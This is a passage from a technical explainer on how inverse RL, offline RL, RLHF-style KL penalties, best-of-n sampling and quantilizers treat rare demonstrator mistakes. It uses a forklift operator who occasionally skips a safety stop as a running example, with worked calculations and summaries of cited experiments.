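*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended Scobee and Sastry's approach. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting formula, which replaces the yes-or-no rule with a score φ between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation. The probability of a run is multiplied by the scores of all its actions, so a skip makes the run less probable but not impossible. Ignoring the three seconds, the score that best fits a 0.1% skip rate is about 0.001. Since −log 0.001 = 6.9, the soft constraint fits the data just as the finite penalty did.

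The difference is in how the planner uses it. Each action gets a cost of 1 − φ, which is nearly 1 for a skip, and the planner maximizes its reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. With a budget of zero, it never skips, however much time that would save. If the engineer sets the budget at the operator's average of 0.2 skips per shift, a planner rewarded for speed will skip about as often as the operator did, but where it saves the most time rather than at random. If it saves the most time at the busiest corners, the same number of skips becomes more dangerous.

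Liu and colleagues also describe a budget for whole runs, in which a run's cost is 1 minus the product of its scores. One skip brings this cost close to 1, so further skips in the same shift add almost nothing to it. The operator skips at least one stop in 18% of shifts. If the engineer set the budget to allow skips in that share of shifts, a planner with memory could skip all 200 stops in each of them. Its overall skip rate would then be 18%, 180 times the operator's. A budget near zero prevents this.

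In one experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of demonstrations that were flawed. A simulated running robot earned reward for the distance it covered and could move backward more easily than forward, but it was not allowed to go more than three units behind the origin. They made the demonstrator act randomly at times, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its runs violated this constraint. They then trained four constraint learners on each set of demonstrations and measured how often the resulting policies violated the constraint.

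As the share of flawed runs increased, violations rose significantly and the policies earned less reward before breaking the rule. Performance fell most for the two learners that work by distinguishing demonstrations from their own behavior. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but it also did much worse when 80% of the runs were flawed.

With clean demonstrations on the same robot, the maximum-entropy learner broke the rule in 40% of its test runs, and one of the two classifier-based learners did so in 47%. The other two methods never broke it. Much of the unsafe behavior therefore came from the learners rather than the demonstrator.

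The lowest rate in this experiment, 20% of runs, is close to the 18% of shifts in which the forklift operator skips at least one stop. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the operator usually makes one mistake in such a shift, while a robot that wanders behind the line breaks the rule at every step until it returns.

If someone can identify the flawed runs, the learner can use that information. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, and allows for violations of different severity. A supervisor could rank shifts without skips above shifts with one, and those above shifts with several. Every skip would then count as evidence for the rule. But the supervisor would first have to notice the skips, which don't show up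 in the pallet counts.

### Allowing for isolated mistakes

Zheng, Liu and Ni give each recorded action its own reliability α, between 0 and 1, which multiplies Q in the exponential rule. At α = 0, the model treats the action as a random choice, so the action provides no evidence about the reward. Their prior assumes that nearly all actions have α close to 1 but allows a few near 0. The algorithm alternates between estimating the reward and estimating each action's reliability until both estimates converge.

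A simplified version shows why this helps. Let a share s of the operator's decisions be random and the rest follow the exponential rule. This is the form of Beliaev and colleagues' mixture, with s in place of 1 − ρ. The predicted skip rate is

(1 − s)/(1 + e^c) + s/2.

With s = 0.002, random decisions alone account for a 0.1% skip rate, so the penalty can be as large as the prior allows and the 72-second trade-off disappears. This result depends heavily on the assumed share. With s = 0.001, random decisions explain only half of the skips, and the best-fitting penalty is 7.6, barely higher than before.

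Like Beliaev and colleagues' mixture, the reliability model can explain scattered slips as noise, but not the operator's habit of skipping 80% of the time at the dock. If the reward can take a separate value at the dock, the learner will conclude that the operator prefers to skip there.

Zheng, Liu and Ni tested their method on simulated grid worlds in which 10% of the runs came from a demonstrator who acted almost at random. The method estimated the reward more accurately than ordinary Bayesian inference and was better at identifying the bad runs. They also tested it on more than 3,000 taxi trips from Shenzhen. In about 10% of the training trips, the taxi was empty or the driver made an obvious detour. The method predicted the routes of ordinary trips with passengers better than the alternatives did. The researchers didn't vary the 10% share, so the tests don't show how performance changes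 with the frequency of mistakes.

In the grid-world tests, every action in a run shared one reliability value. This suits a demonstrator who is unreliable throughout a run, such as a dishonest taxi driver, but not an operator who skips one stop in a shift of 200 decisions. The other 199 make the whole shift look reliable, so the skip keeps most of its influence on the inferred reward. Separating the skip from the other decisions requires a reliability value for each action.

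### When the assumed rationality is wrong

Most of these methods need a value for β, and nobody can measure a person's β directly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) calculates the effect of assuming the wrong value. The exponential rule depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a demonstrator whose β is 10% lower than the learner assumes behaves exactly like one with the assumed β and a reward 10% smaller. The learner infers the smaller reward, and more demonstrations narrow its estimate around that wrong value.

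If β is the assumed value and β* the true one, the mismatch adds an error of at most

(β*/β − 1)² × K,

up to a constant factor, where K depends on the true reward and the environment. A 10% mismatch contributes 0.01K and a 20% mismatch 0.04K, so small misjudgments do little harm. The ordinary estimation error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, but this term remains.

The result applies only if some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behavior in every environment. The allowed mismatch depends on the square of the horizon. For a reward vector of length 1 and the settings of the paper's experiments, which used runs of 100 steps, it is only about five parts in a million. Errors near a smooth optimum usually grow quadratically, so the pattern may well hold for larger mismatches, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The theorem's performance measure also includes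 a bonus for random behavior, so even its ideal policy skips some stops.

The formula suggests that underestimating rationality is worse than overestimating it: assuming half the true β gives a factor of 1, while assuming twice the true β gives 0.25. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, reports grid-world experiments, with simulated demonstrators ranging from random to optimal, in which slight underestimates of β did better than overestimates. With little data, a deliberate underestimate did best. These results don't contradict the formula, which gives only an upper limit. One possible explanation for them, based on the 0.69/c threshold, is that a learner assuming a lower β infers less from each mistake.

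### Goals and errors that predict the same behavior

A more basic objection is that behavior alone can't separate what people want from how they err. An operator with β = 1 and a penalty of 6.9 for skipping skips 0.1% of stops. So does an operator with β = −1 and a reward of 6.9 for skipping, who wants to skip but almost always picks the worse action. The two can't be told apart from any amount of driving data. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help much either, because the two descriptions differ only in the signs of β and the reward.

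That second operator is absurd, but the dock habit has several believable explanations. The operator may value finishing on time more than stopping, may wrongly believe that nobody walks there late in the day, or may be too tired to remember the rule. Any of these could produce an 80% skip rate. A planner that serves the operator's goals would keep the habit in the first case and drop it in the other two.

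The objection is correct for a learner that assumes nothing about how the demonstrator errs, so practical methods add assumptions. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the demonstrator's reward together with the demonstrator's beliefs about how the world works, using a prior over how accurate those beliefs are. In simulated robot tasks, the learned policy was robust when the prior favored highly accurate beliefs. At the dock, however, such a prior would make a mistaken belief about pedestrians seem unlikely and so favor the conclusion that the operator wants to skip.

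*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes instead that each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far their performance falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward that is consistent with all the limits. If the forklift operator loses at most one unit of reward per shift and skips 0.2 stops in an average shift, the penalty for a skip can't exceed five units. If skipping were good, the operator would be missing 199.8 chances to skip per shift, so the value of a skip can't exceed 0.005 units. The limit therefore rules out any strong preference for skipping, but it also caps the penalty, and someone has to know the limit beforehand.

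Abbeel and Ng's feature matching avoids the problem because it doesn't need to identify the reward, but it guarantees only performance as good as the demonstrator's.

When assumptions about the demonstrator are weak, demonstrations in new environments can help. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. In simulations, this method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. Choosing environments can also separate a slip from a trade-off. For example, a driving simulator could make each stop delay the operator by 60 seconds instead of three. If the operator considers a skipped stop as bad as a 72-second delay, the advantage of stopping falls to 1.2 units and the skip rate rises to 23%. If the skips are accidents, the rate stays near 0.1%. Twenty such corners would usually be enough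 to tell, since an operator with a 23% skip rate has only a 0.5% chance of stopping at all of them. However, an operator who becomes careless when hurried would also skip more, and the learner would mistake that carelessness for a preference.

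## Offline reinforcement learning and actions that are rare in the data

An offline reinforcement learner doesn't have to infer what the operator wanted, because every entry in its log has a reward. That reward largely determines whether the learner repeats a rare mistake. If the reward counts only seconds saved, skipping a stop looks three seconds better than stopping. If the warehouse also deducts six seconds for each skip, skipping looks three seconds worse. In either case, the learner has to estimate the difference from the few skips in the log.

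### Why actions missing from the log look good

For each action in each situation, the learner estimates Q, the expected total reward. In training, it moves each estimate toward a target:

reward + γ × (highest Q of any action in the next situation),

where γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. The log can correct the estimates only for actions it contains. If no operator ever reversed through a blind corner, the network's value for reversing is a guess. Some guesses are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. The error then enters the target for the previous situation and spreads backward through the run. A learner that could drive would try reversing and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't.

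Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard algorithm on a million recorded steps from an expert controller of a simulated hopping robot. The learner soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same problem with a simulated running robot. The learner's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were huge, and more expert data didn't help. Unconstrained learners often did well on data from a random policy, in which every action appears, but failed on near-optimal data, which contains no examples of mistakes.

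### Two kinds of constraint

The usual remedy is to keep the learner close to the log. A distribution constraint penalizes the learner for choosing actions at different rates from the demonstrator. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, write the general form as

expected reward − α × D(learner's policy, demonstrator's policy),

where D measures how far apart the two policies are and α sets the strength of the penalty. If D is the KL divergence, which developers also use to restrain language models, the best policy multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by e^(Q/α) and rescales the results.

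Under a support constraint, as Kumar, Tucker and colleagues define it, the learner may not take any action that the demonstrator takes with probability ε or less. It may take any other action at any rate, regardless of how often the demonstrator takes it. A skip with a rate of 0.001 is therefore forbidden at ε = 0.01 and unrestricted at ε = 0.0001.

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-constrained method, InAC, that still chooses actions partly at random. InAC divides each recorded action's weight by the demonstrator's probability of taking it, so each skip counts 1,000 times. The demonstrator's rates then cancel out, and InAC chooses each action in the log with probability proportional to e^(Q/α).

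With α equal to one second and a skip that looks three seconds better than stopping, the distribution constraint gives a skip rate of 2% and InAC gives 95%. If the skip looks three seconds worse, the rates are 0.005% and 4.7%. In this second case, InAC skips 47 times as often as the operator, even though the reward discourages skipping, because it discards the evidence that the operator almost always stops. A support-constrained learner that always takes the highest-valued action would never skip here.

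*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for ignoring how often actions appear in the data. Ordinary distribution constraints hold the learner most tightly to the most frequent actions, so they can keep it behaving poorly when good actions are rare. At the loading dock late in the shift, where the operator skips 80% of stops, such a constraint would push the learner toward skipping. The same constraint helps at ordinary corners, where it protects against learning a rare shortcut.

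### BCQ's cutoff

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy. Its simplest version, for tasks with a limited number of situations and actions, considers only actions that the log contains for the current situation. One recorded skip at a corner makes skipping available there. The learner then skips every time if the reward favors speed, 1,000 times as often as the operator, but never skips if the warehouse deducts six seconds for it. In an environment without randomness, the learner provably earns at least as much of the recorded reward as the demonstrator from any recorded situation. A policy that always skips therefore satisfies the theorem if the reward omits the danger.

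For continuous actions, BCQ trains a model to imitate the demonstrator, draws several candidate actions from it, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest value. The number of candidates, n, determines how often a rare action is available. If the model reproduces the operator's rate exactly and skips look better than stops, the learner skips with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

This is 1% with ten candidates and 63% with 1,000.

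*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) adapts BCQ to small, discrete sets of actions. This version allows an action only if its estimated probability, divided by that of the most likely action, exceeds a threshold, set to 0.3 in the paper. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning at a threshold of 0 and imitation at a threshold of 1. For the skipped stop, the ratio is 0.001/0.999, well below the threshold of 0.3, so the learner never skips at an ordinary corner, whatever the reward.

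With only two actions, a threshold of 0.3 removes any action with a local rate below about 23%. At the dock late in the shift, the ratio of stopping to skipping is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the learner has to skip whether the warehouse deducts six seconds or six hours for it. A frequency cutoff that removes rare slips also removes the safe action wherever a bad habit has made it rare.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested this version on nine Atari games with ten million recorded steps per game. The demonstrator was a partly trained program that took random actions 20% of the time in most episodes. BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the demonstrator's performance without the random actions. The researchers describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. The threshold would explain this, because in a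 game with six actions, each action chosen only at random would have a probability of about 3%, far too low to pass.

### BEAR's small samples

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues designed BEAR to enforce a support constraint without estimating the demonstrator's probabilities. It draws a few actions from the log and a few from the learner, and measures the difference between the two samples with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. The average discrepancy over all situations has to stay below 0.05. Samples of about four or five actions worked best. A skip with a rate of 0.001 would appear in only 0.5% of five-action samples from the log.

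BEAR was built for continuous actions, but its limit can also be worked out for the forklift example. If the statistic treats stopping and driving on as completely dissimilar, a discrepancy of 0.05 corresponds to a skip rate of about 3.5%. Because the limit applies to the average, the learner could skip every stop in 3.5% of situations and none elsewhere. When BEAR acts, it also draws several actions from its trained policy and takes the one with the highest value. If that action is skipping, ten draws raise a 3.5% chance of skipping to 30%.

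On data from a half-trained demonstrator, BEAR consistently outperformed the original BCQ, which performed about as well as behavior cloning. Replacing BEAR's statistic with a KL divergence worsened its performance on such data.

### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents a method that never evaluates unseen actions. It replaces the maximum over all actions with a value V for each situation, fitted to the values of the recorded actions. The fit minimizes a squared error in which actions better than V have weight τ and worse ones have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5, V is the average of these values, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

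Let the skip be better than the stop by an amount Δ and have rate p. V then lies above the stop's value by

Δ × τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)).

At p = 0.001, this is 0.2% of Δ for τ = 0.7 and 0.9% for τ = 0.9, the two settings in the main experiments. The learner therefore values each corner almost as if it would always stop there. Reaching half of Δ would require τ = 0.999. However, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ lowered the method's total benchmark score by 16.2%. According to *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), τ = 0.7 is still typical.

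The method then trains its policy by behavior cloning, weighting each recorded action by e^(β(Q − V)), where β controls how much the reward matters. This is a distribution constraint. With β equal to 1 per second, a skip that looks three seconds better has a weight of about 20, which raises its rate from 0.1% to 2%. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weight at 100, which limits the skip's rate to about 9% unless it looks enormously better than the stop. A policy that samples its actions would then skip up to 90 times as often as the operator, while a greedy one would always stop.

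With a weight of 100, the greedy policy starts to skip once the local skip rate reaches about 1%, because skipping is then the more likely action. If the log records location but not time of day, the skip rate at the dock is 4%, and a large enough gain makes the greedy policy skip there at every hour.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers the values of actions that the learner takes more often than the demonstrator. Singh and colleagues give the adjustment after one round of training as

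Q = target − α × (learner's probability / demonstrator's probability − 1).

A learner that skipped every time would have a ratio of 1/0.001, so the penalty on skipping would be 999α. If training settles where stopping and skipping have equal adjusted values, the learner's skip rate is

p + p(1 − p)Δ/α.

With a gain of three seconds and α equal to one second, the learner skips 0.4% of stops. The gain would have to be 1,000 seconds for it to skip every stop. If skipping looks worse than stopping by slightly more than α, the learner never skips.

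The table compares the methods at an ordinary blind corner, assuming perfect value estimates. For methods that use them, α is one second and β is 1 per second.

| Method | Skip looks 3 seconds better | Skip looks 3 seconds worse |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, sampled | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| BCQ, any recorded action allowed | 100% | 0% |
| BEAR, one draw from the policy | up to about 3.5% | 0% |
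| InAC | 95% | 4.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning, sampled | 2% | 0.005% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.4% | 0% |

### One strength for every situation

Singh and colleagues point out that drivers behave almost identically at a red light but vary widely when merging onto a highway. A distribution constraint has the same strength α in both situations. If it's strong enough to keep the learner stopping at red lights, it also makes the learner copy the bad merges.

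ReDS modifies CQL by training a second policy to find actions that are common in the data but have low value, and then lowering the values of those actions. The constraint to stay close to the data remains tight where demonstrators agree and loosens where they differ. The learner would stay close to the operator's near-perfect record at an ordinary corner but have more freedom to follow the reward at the dock. That freedom is an improvement only if the reward penalizes skipping.

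The researchers tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes, with demonstrators whose randomness or bias varied from place to place.

| Method | Medium maze, noisy | Medium maze, biased | Large maze, noisy | Large maze, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 44 | 48 | 39 | 41 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 55 | 73 | 42 | 50 |
| ReDS | 73 | 74 | 53 | 45 |

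ReDS had the best score in three of the four cases, and its advantage was largest on the noisy data, where variability differed most between places. BEAR's scores of zero show that a method designed around a support constraint can still fail if it can't enforce the constraint well. The scores are averages of three training runs, each measured at its best point.

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods such as implicit Q-learning, which learn only from recorded actions, often fail to suppress poor actions when those dominate the data.

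### Estimating a value from one example

So far the learner has known exactly how good a skip is. In practice it has about Np examples, where N is the number of corners in the log. That is one skip in 1,000 corners and 100 in 100,000. If the time a truck takes after a corner varies with a standard deviation σ for unrelated reasons, the typical error in the skip's estimated value is

σ / √(Np).

With σ = 20 seconds, the error is 20 seconds with one skip in the log and 2 seconds with 100. The estimate for stopping is much more precise, because the log has 999 times as many examples of stopping as of skipping.

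Suppose the warehouse penalizes each skip by six seconds, so that skipping is three seconds worse on average. If the log contains only one skip at a given kind of corner, there is a 44% chance that clear aisles made skipping look better. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value would then skip at every corner of that kind. If the log covers 50 kinds of corner with one skip each, the learner would skip at about 22 of them.

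Implicit Q-learning reduces one form of this problem. Kostrikov and colleagues fit Q to the average outcome of each action before weighting V toward the better actions, so that one lucky outcome doesn't make an action look good. But averaging can't help when the data contain only one outcome for an action.

The standard answer is pessimism, in which the learner subtracts from each action's estimated value a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples of that action grows. The table shows how often a learner would adopt the skip with and without a penalty of two standard errors. The calculation assumes normally distributed variation, exactly the expected number of skips, and a known value for stopping.

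| Corners in the log | Skips | Skip really 3 seconds worse: no penalty | With penalty | Skip really 3 seconds better: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 44% | 1.6% | 56% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.7% | 68% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 7% | 0.02% | 93% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | about 0% | about 100% | 99.7% |

More data makes the learner safer if the reward penalizes skips, but less safe if the reward omits the danger. Pessimism delays this second effect but doesn't prevent it. In that case, the chance that the learner adopts skipping passes 50% at about 178 recorded skips, or 178,000 corners. The chance depends on the number of skips in the log, so an operator who skips one stop in 10,000 would produce the same result after 1.78 million corners.

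### Accidents too rare to appear

Even when the reward penalizes collisions, the log may not contain any. Suppose one skip in 10,000 causes a collision, which the warehouse counts as a loss of 100,000 seconds. Each skip then saves three seconds but loses ten on average to collisions. But a log with 100 skips has a 99% chance of containing no collision, and in such a log skipping looks three seconds better.

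A penalty based on the variation in the log doesn't fix this, because the standard deviation in the log is 20 seconds, while the true figure, including collisions, is about 1,000. The learner needs information from outside the log about how bad the worst outcome could be. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a penalty that includes a term proportional to the full range of possible rewards divided by the number of examples. For the collision, ignoring a logarithmic factor, this term would be 1,000 seconds after 100 skips. It would fall below the three seconds saved only after about 33,000 skips, when about three collisions would be expected in the log.

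### How much of the best behavior the log covers

Coverage theory describes what a log must contain for a pessimistic learner to do well. Kumar, Hong and colleagues use a coefficient, C*, from earlier work by Rashidinejad and colleagues. C* is the largest ratio, across all situation-action pairs, of how often the best policy produces a pair to how often that pair appears in the log. The log needs to cover only the actions that the best policy takes.

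If total reward per run is between 0 and 1, the limits on how far each learner falls short of the best policy are, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

behavior cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

pessimistic offline learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N,

where |S| is again the number of situations. With a perfect demonstrator, C* is 1, and no offline method can improve on cloning's guarantee without further assumptions. For the forklift, if stopping is best and skips don't affect later situations, C* is 1/0.999. The first term for cloning is then about 0.1 with H = 200, and it never shrinks, because cloning keeps copying the skips. Both terms for the pessimistic learner shrink to zero as the log grows.

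If skipping is the best action under the reward, C* rises to 1,000, and the same guarantee takes 1,000 times as much data. A pessimistic learner can therefore learn to stop from far less data than it needs to learn to skip, but a company with a large fleet may well collect enough for both.

### Mistakes as warnings

A recorded mistake helps an offline learner if the reward shows that it was a mistake. Kumar, Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks in which the robot earns a reward only for success. They trained CQL on data from noisy versions of a scripted expert, including failed attempts, and compared it with behavior cloning trained on an equal amount of clean expert data.

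| Task | Cloning, clean data | CQL, clean data | CQL, clean data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

CQL did far better with the noisy data than with the clean data. The failed attempts included examples of what to avoid and covered situations that the expert never entered. On clean data, untuned CQL was often no better than cloning, so its advantage depends on both the data and the tuning.

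BCQ showed a similar benefit when it learned from a demonstrator that chose 30% of its actions at random and added noise to the rest. BCQ clearly outperformed the demonstrator, while behavior cloning did poorly. Both experiments used far more noise than one mistake in 1,000, and in both the reward measured what the researchers cared about. The six-second deduction would give the forklift learner a similar signal, though a small log would contain few examples of the deduction.

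### Safe behavior with the wrong reward

An offline learner sometimes behaves well even when its reward is useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. They replaced the true rewards in many datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. On several datasets from a simulated hopping robot, policies trained on these rewards outperformed both the demonstrator and behavior cloning, and kept the robot upright for longer.

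The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner tends to stay in situations that the data covers, whatever the reward. Recording stopped when the robot fell, so the long recordings were those in which it stayed upright, and staying within the data meant not falling. In another simulated task, every recording had the same length, and policies trained with the wrong rewards usually did no better than the demonstrator. The choice of reward also mattered more when the data came from several demonstrators, because there were more ways to stay within it.

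The forklift log has little of this protection. Its recordings don't end when the operator skips a stop, so skipping doesn't lead the learner out of the data. Li and colleagues mention that an expert who takes very bad actions with small probability can be a good source for imitation, yet the expert's data may not protect against a wrong reward. If the log contained only stops, a sufficiently pessimistic learner would stop under any reward, but once it contains skips, a reward for speed can favor them.

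The researchers also proved that a pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe situations if the data cover only safe situations and a safe policy exists within them. In a preliminary test, they deleted every step that carried a penalty in a safety benchmark and trained ordinary offline learners on the rest. These learners performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, though they still incurred substantial penalties in tasks that required moving in a circle.

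That guarantee depends on what the demonstrator's behavior could lead to, including outcomes that by chance don't appear in the log. If the operator's 100 skips all passed through empty crossings, every recorded situation looks safe. The learner can't tell from the log that the same action could put the truck in a crossing with a pedestrian.

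## Reward optimization that starts from an imitated policy

Many imitators, unlike offline learners, also learn by acting. After training a policy to imitate, developers let it act, score the results and shift it toward behavior that scores well. Language models commonly go through a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of texts, supplies the score. To limit drift from the imitated policy, developers subtract a KL penalty of strength α from the score. Some offline learners use the same kind of distribution constraint.

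*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the KL penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. For example, a forklift rewarded for speed would skip every stop. With the penalty, the best policy weights each imitated run by e^(reward/α), as in the offline case. What happens to a rare mistake then depends on its reward and on how many nats of KL divergence it would take to make the mistake common.

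### The price of a rare action

If the imitated policy skips a stop with probability p, raising that probability to q costs

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

nats of KL divergence. Making the skip certain costs log(1/p), which is 6.9 nats at p = 0.001. Raising it to one half costs 2.8 nats, and raising it to 10% costs only 0.37. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make any action certain if its imitated probability is above e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. An operator who is ten times as careful adds just 2.3 nats to the price.

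Over a whole shift, the KL divergence from the imitated policy depends on how the operator's skips cluster. If they are independent, skipping all 200 stops gives a divergence of 1,382 nats. A limit of 10 nats, spread evenly over the shift, allows the skip rate to rise to 2.3%, or 4.6 expected skips instead of 0.2.

Suppose instead that one shift in 1,000 came from a driver who never stopped, and that every other driver always did. The overall skip rate is still 0.1%. But an imitator that conditions its actions on the shift so far has learned two styles of driving, and switching to the careless one incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats only at the first skip. The other 199 skips add almost nothing to it.

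The effect of the same penalty can therefore depend on whether skips are independent or concentrated in one driver's shifts. Suppose each skip saves three seconds and α is 60 seconds per nat. With independent slips, the best policy skips 0.105% of stops, barely more than the operator does. With the careless driver in the log, skipping throughout a shift saves 600 seconds, and the best policy does so in 96% of shifts.

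### Whether practice finds the mistake

Training by trial and error can reinforce a skip only after the policy has tried one. At a skip rate of 0.1%, this happens quickly, since 64 practice shifts contain about 13 skips. In policy gradient, the simplest form of this training, the log-odds of skipping then rise in proportion to q(1 − q) times the reward gained, where q is the probability of skipping. They rise about 250 times more slowly at 0.1% than at 50%, so the skip rate grows slowly at first and then quickly. Starting from 0.01% instead of 0.1% makes the climb to 50% take about ten times as long, so a low starting rate protects much better in a short training run than in a long one.

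PPO, a widely used training algorithm, limits how much the policy changes in each update. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post on the history of such algorithms, describes this limit as a comparison between the new policy and the one just before the update. But if each update could raise an action's probability by a tenth of its current value, 73 updates would take it from 0.1% to near certainty. Only a comparison with the original imitated policy limits the total change.

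### Choosing the best of many samples

Developers can also optimize without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n outputs from the imitated policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that it keeps a particular output, assuming no ties:

Fⁿ − Gⁿ,

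where F is the share of the imitated policy's outputs that score no higher than this one, and G is the share that score lower. If skipping has the top score, F is 1 and G is 1 − p, which gives the same formula as for BCQ's candidates: at p = 0.001, a system that draws 1,000 samples skips 63% of the time. If stopping scores higher, the probability of a skip is pⁿ, which is practically zero.

Researchers often report the KL divergence of this method as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. For the forklift's two actions, the true divergence at n = 1,000 is 3.7 nats, and it can never exceed 6.9 nats however large n becomes, although the formula grows without bound.

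Selected outputs can also become training data. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 further on best-of-n outputs. If a warehouse trained an imitator on best-of-10 choices and repeated the process twice, the skip rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, then 9.5%, then 63%, the same rate that one round of best-of-1,000 would produce.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits this kind of amplification. It ranks the actions of a trusted policy by score and picks at random from the top fraction f, weighted by how often the trusted policy takes them. Its central property, as stated in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019), is that no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. With f = 0.1, a skip that the trusted policy makes 0.1% of the time can rise to at most 1%. According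 to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is also at most 1/f times that of the trusted policy. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit.

A limit on KL divergence alone is much looser than quantilization. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 diverges from the trusted policy by at most 4.6 nats and skips at most 10% of stops, but an optimizer limited only to 4.6 nats of divergence could skip 75%. The table compares the methods for a single decision in which the unsafe action has the highest score.

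| Rate in the imitated policy | Price of certainty | Highest rate within 10 nats | Best of 1,000 samples | Quantilizer with f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 100% | almost 100% | up to 100% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 100% | 63% | up to 10% |
| 0.01% | 9.2 nats | 100% | 9.5% | up to 1% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 76% | 0.1% | up to 0.01% |

The guarantee caps a quantilizer's expected harm at a multiple of the imitated policy's, so the more harm the imitated policy does, the more the guarantee allows. Suppose a quantilizer ranks whole shifts by speed and samples from the fastest tenth, and shifts differ in speed only because of skipped stops. The operator skips at least one stop in 18% of shifts, so every shift in the fastest tenth contains a skip. Sampling from that tenth raises the average from 0.2 skips per shift to 1.2.

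Applying the method to each decision separately has a different weakness, because the factors multiply. At f = 0.1, an accident that requires three rare actions in a row can become 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. In all three games, ordinary reinforcement learning got high scores but did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better at it. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theory guaranteed anything. The pinball demonstrations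 were 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, points out that anyone with a learned imitator can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1/f samples and keeping the best. Best-of-n obeys the same limit, since it multiplies no probability by more than n. The post argues that the method becomes more powerful and more dangerous as f shrinks, because it reaches both better solutions and stranger ones. A reply defends quantilizers as safer than other optimizers, provided that the imitated behavior is safe and the task needs little selection. Both conditions matter for the forklift, because a policy that skips 0.1% of stops is tolerable at f = 0.5 but dangerous at f = 0.001.

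### Large rewards for almost no divergence

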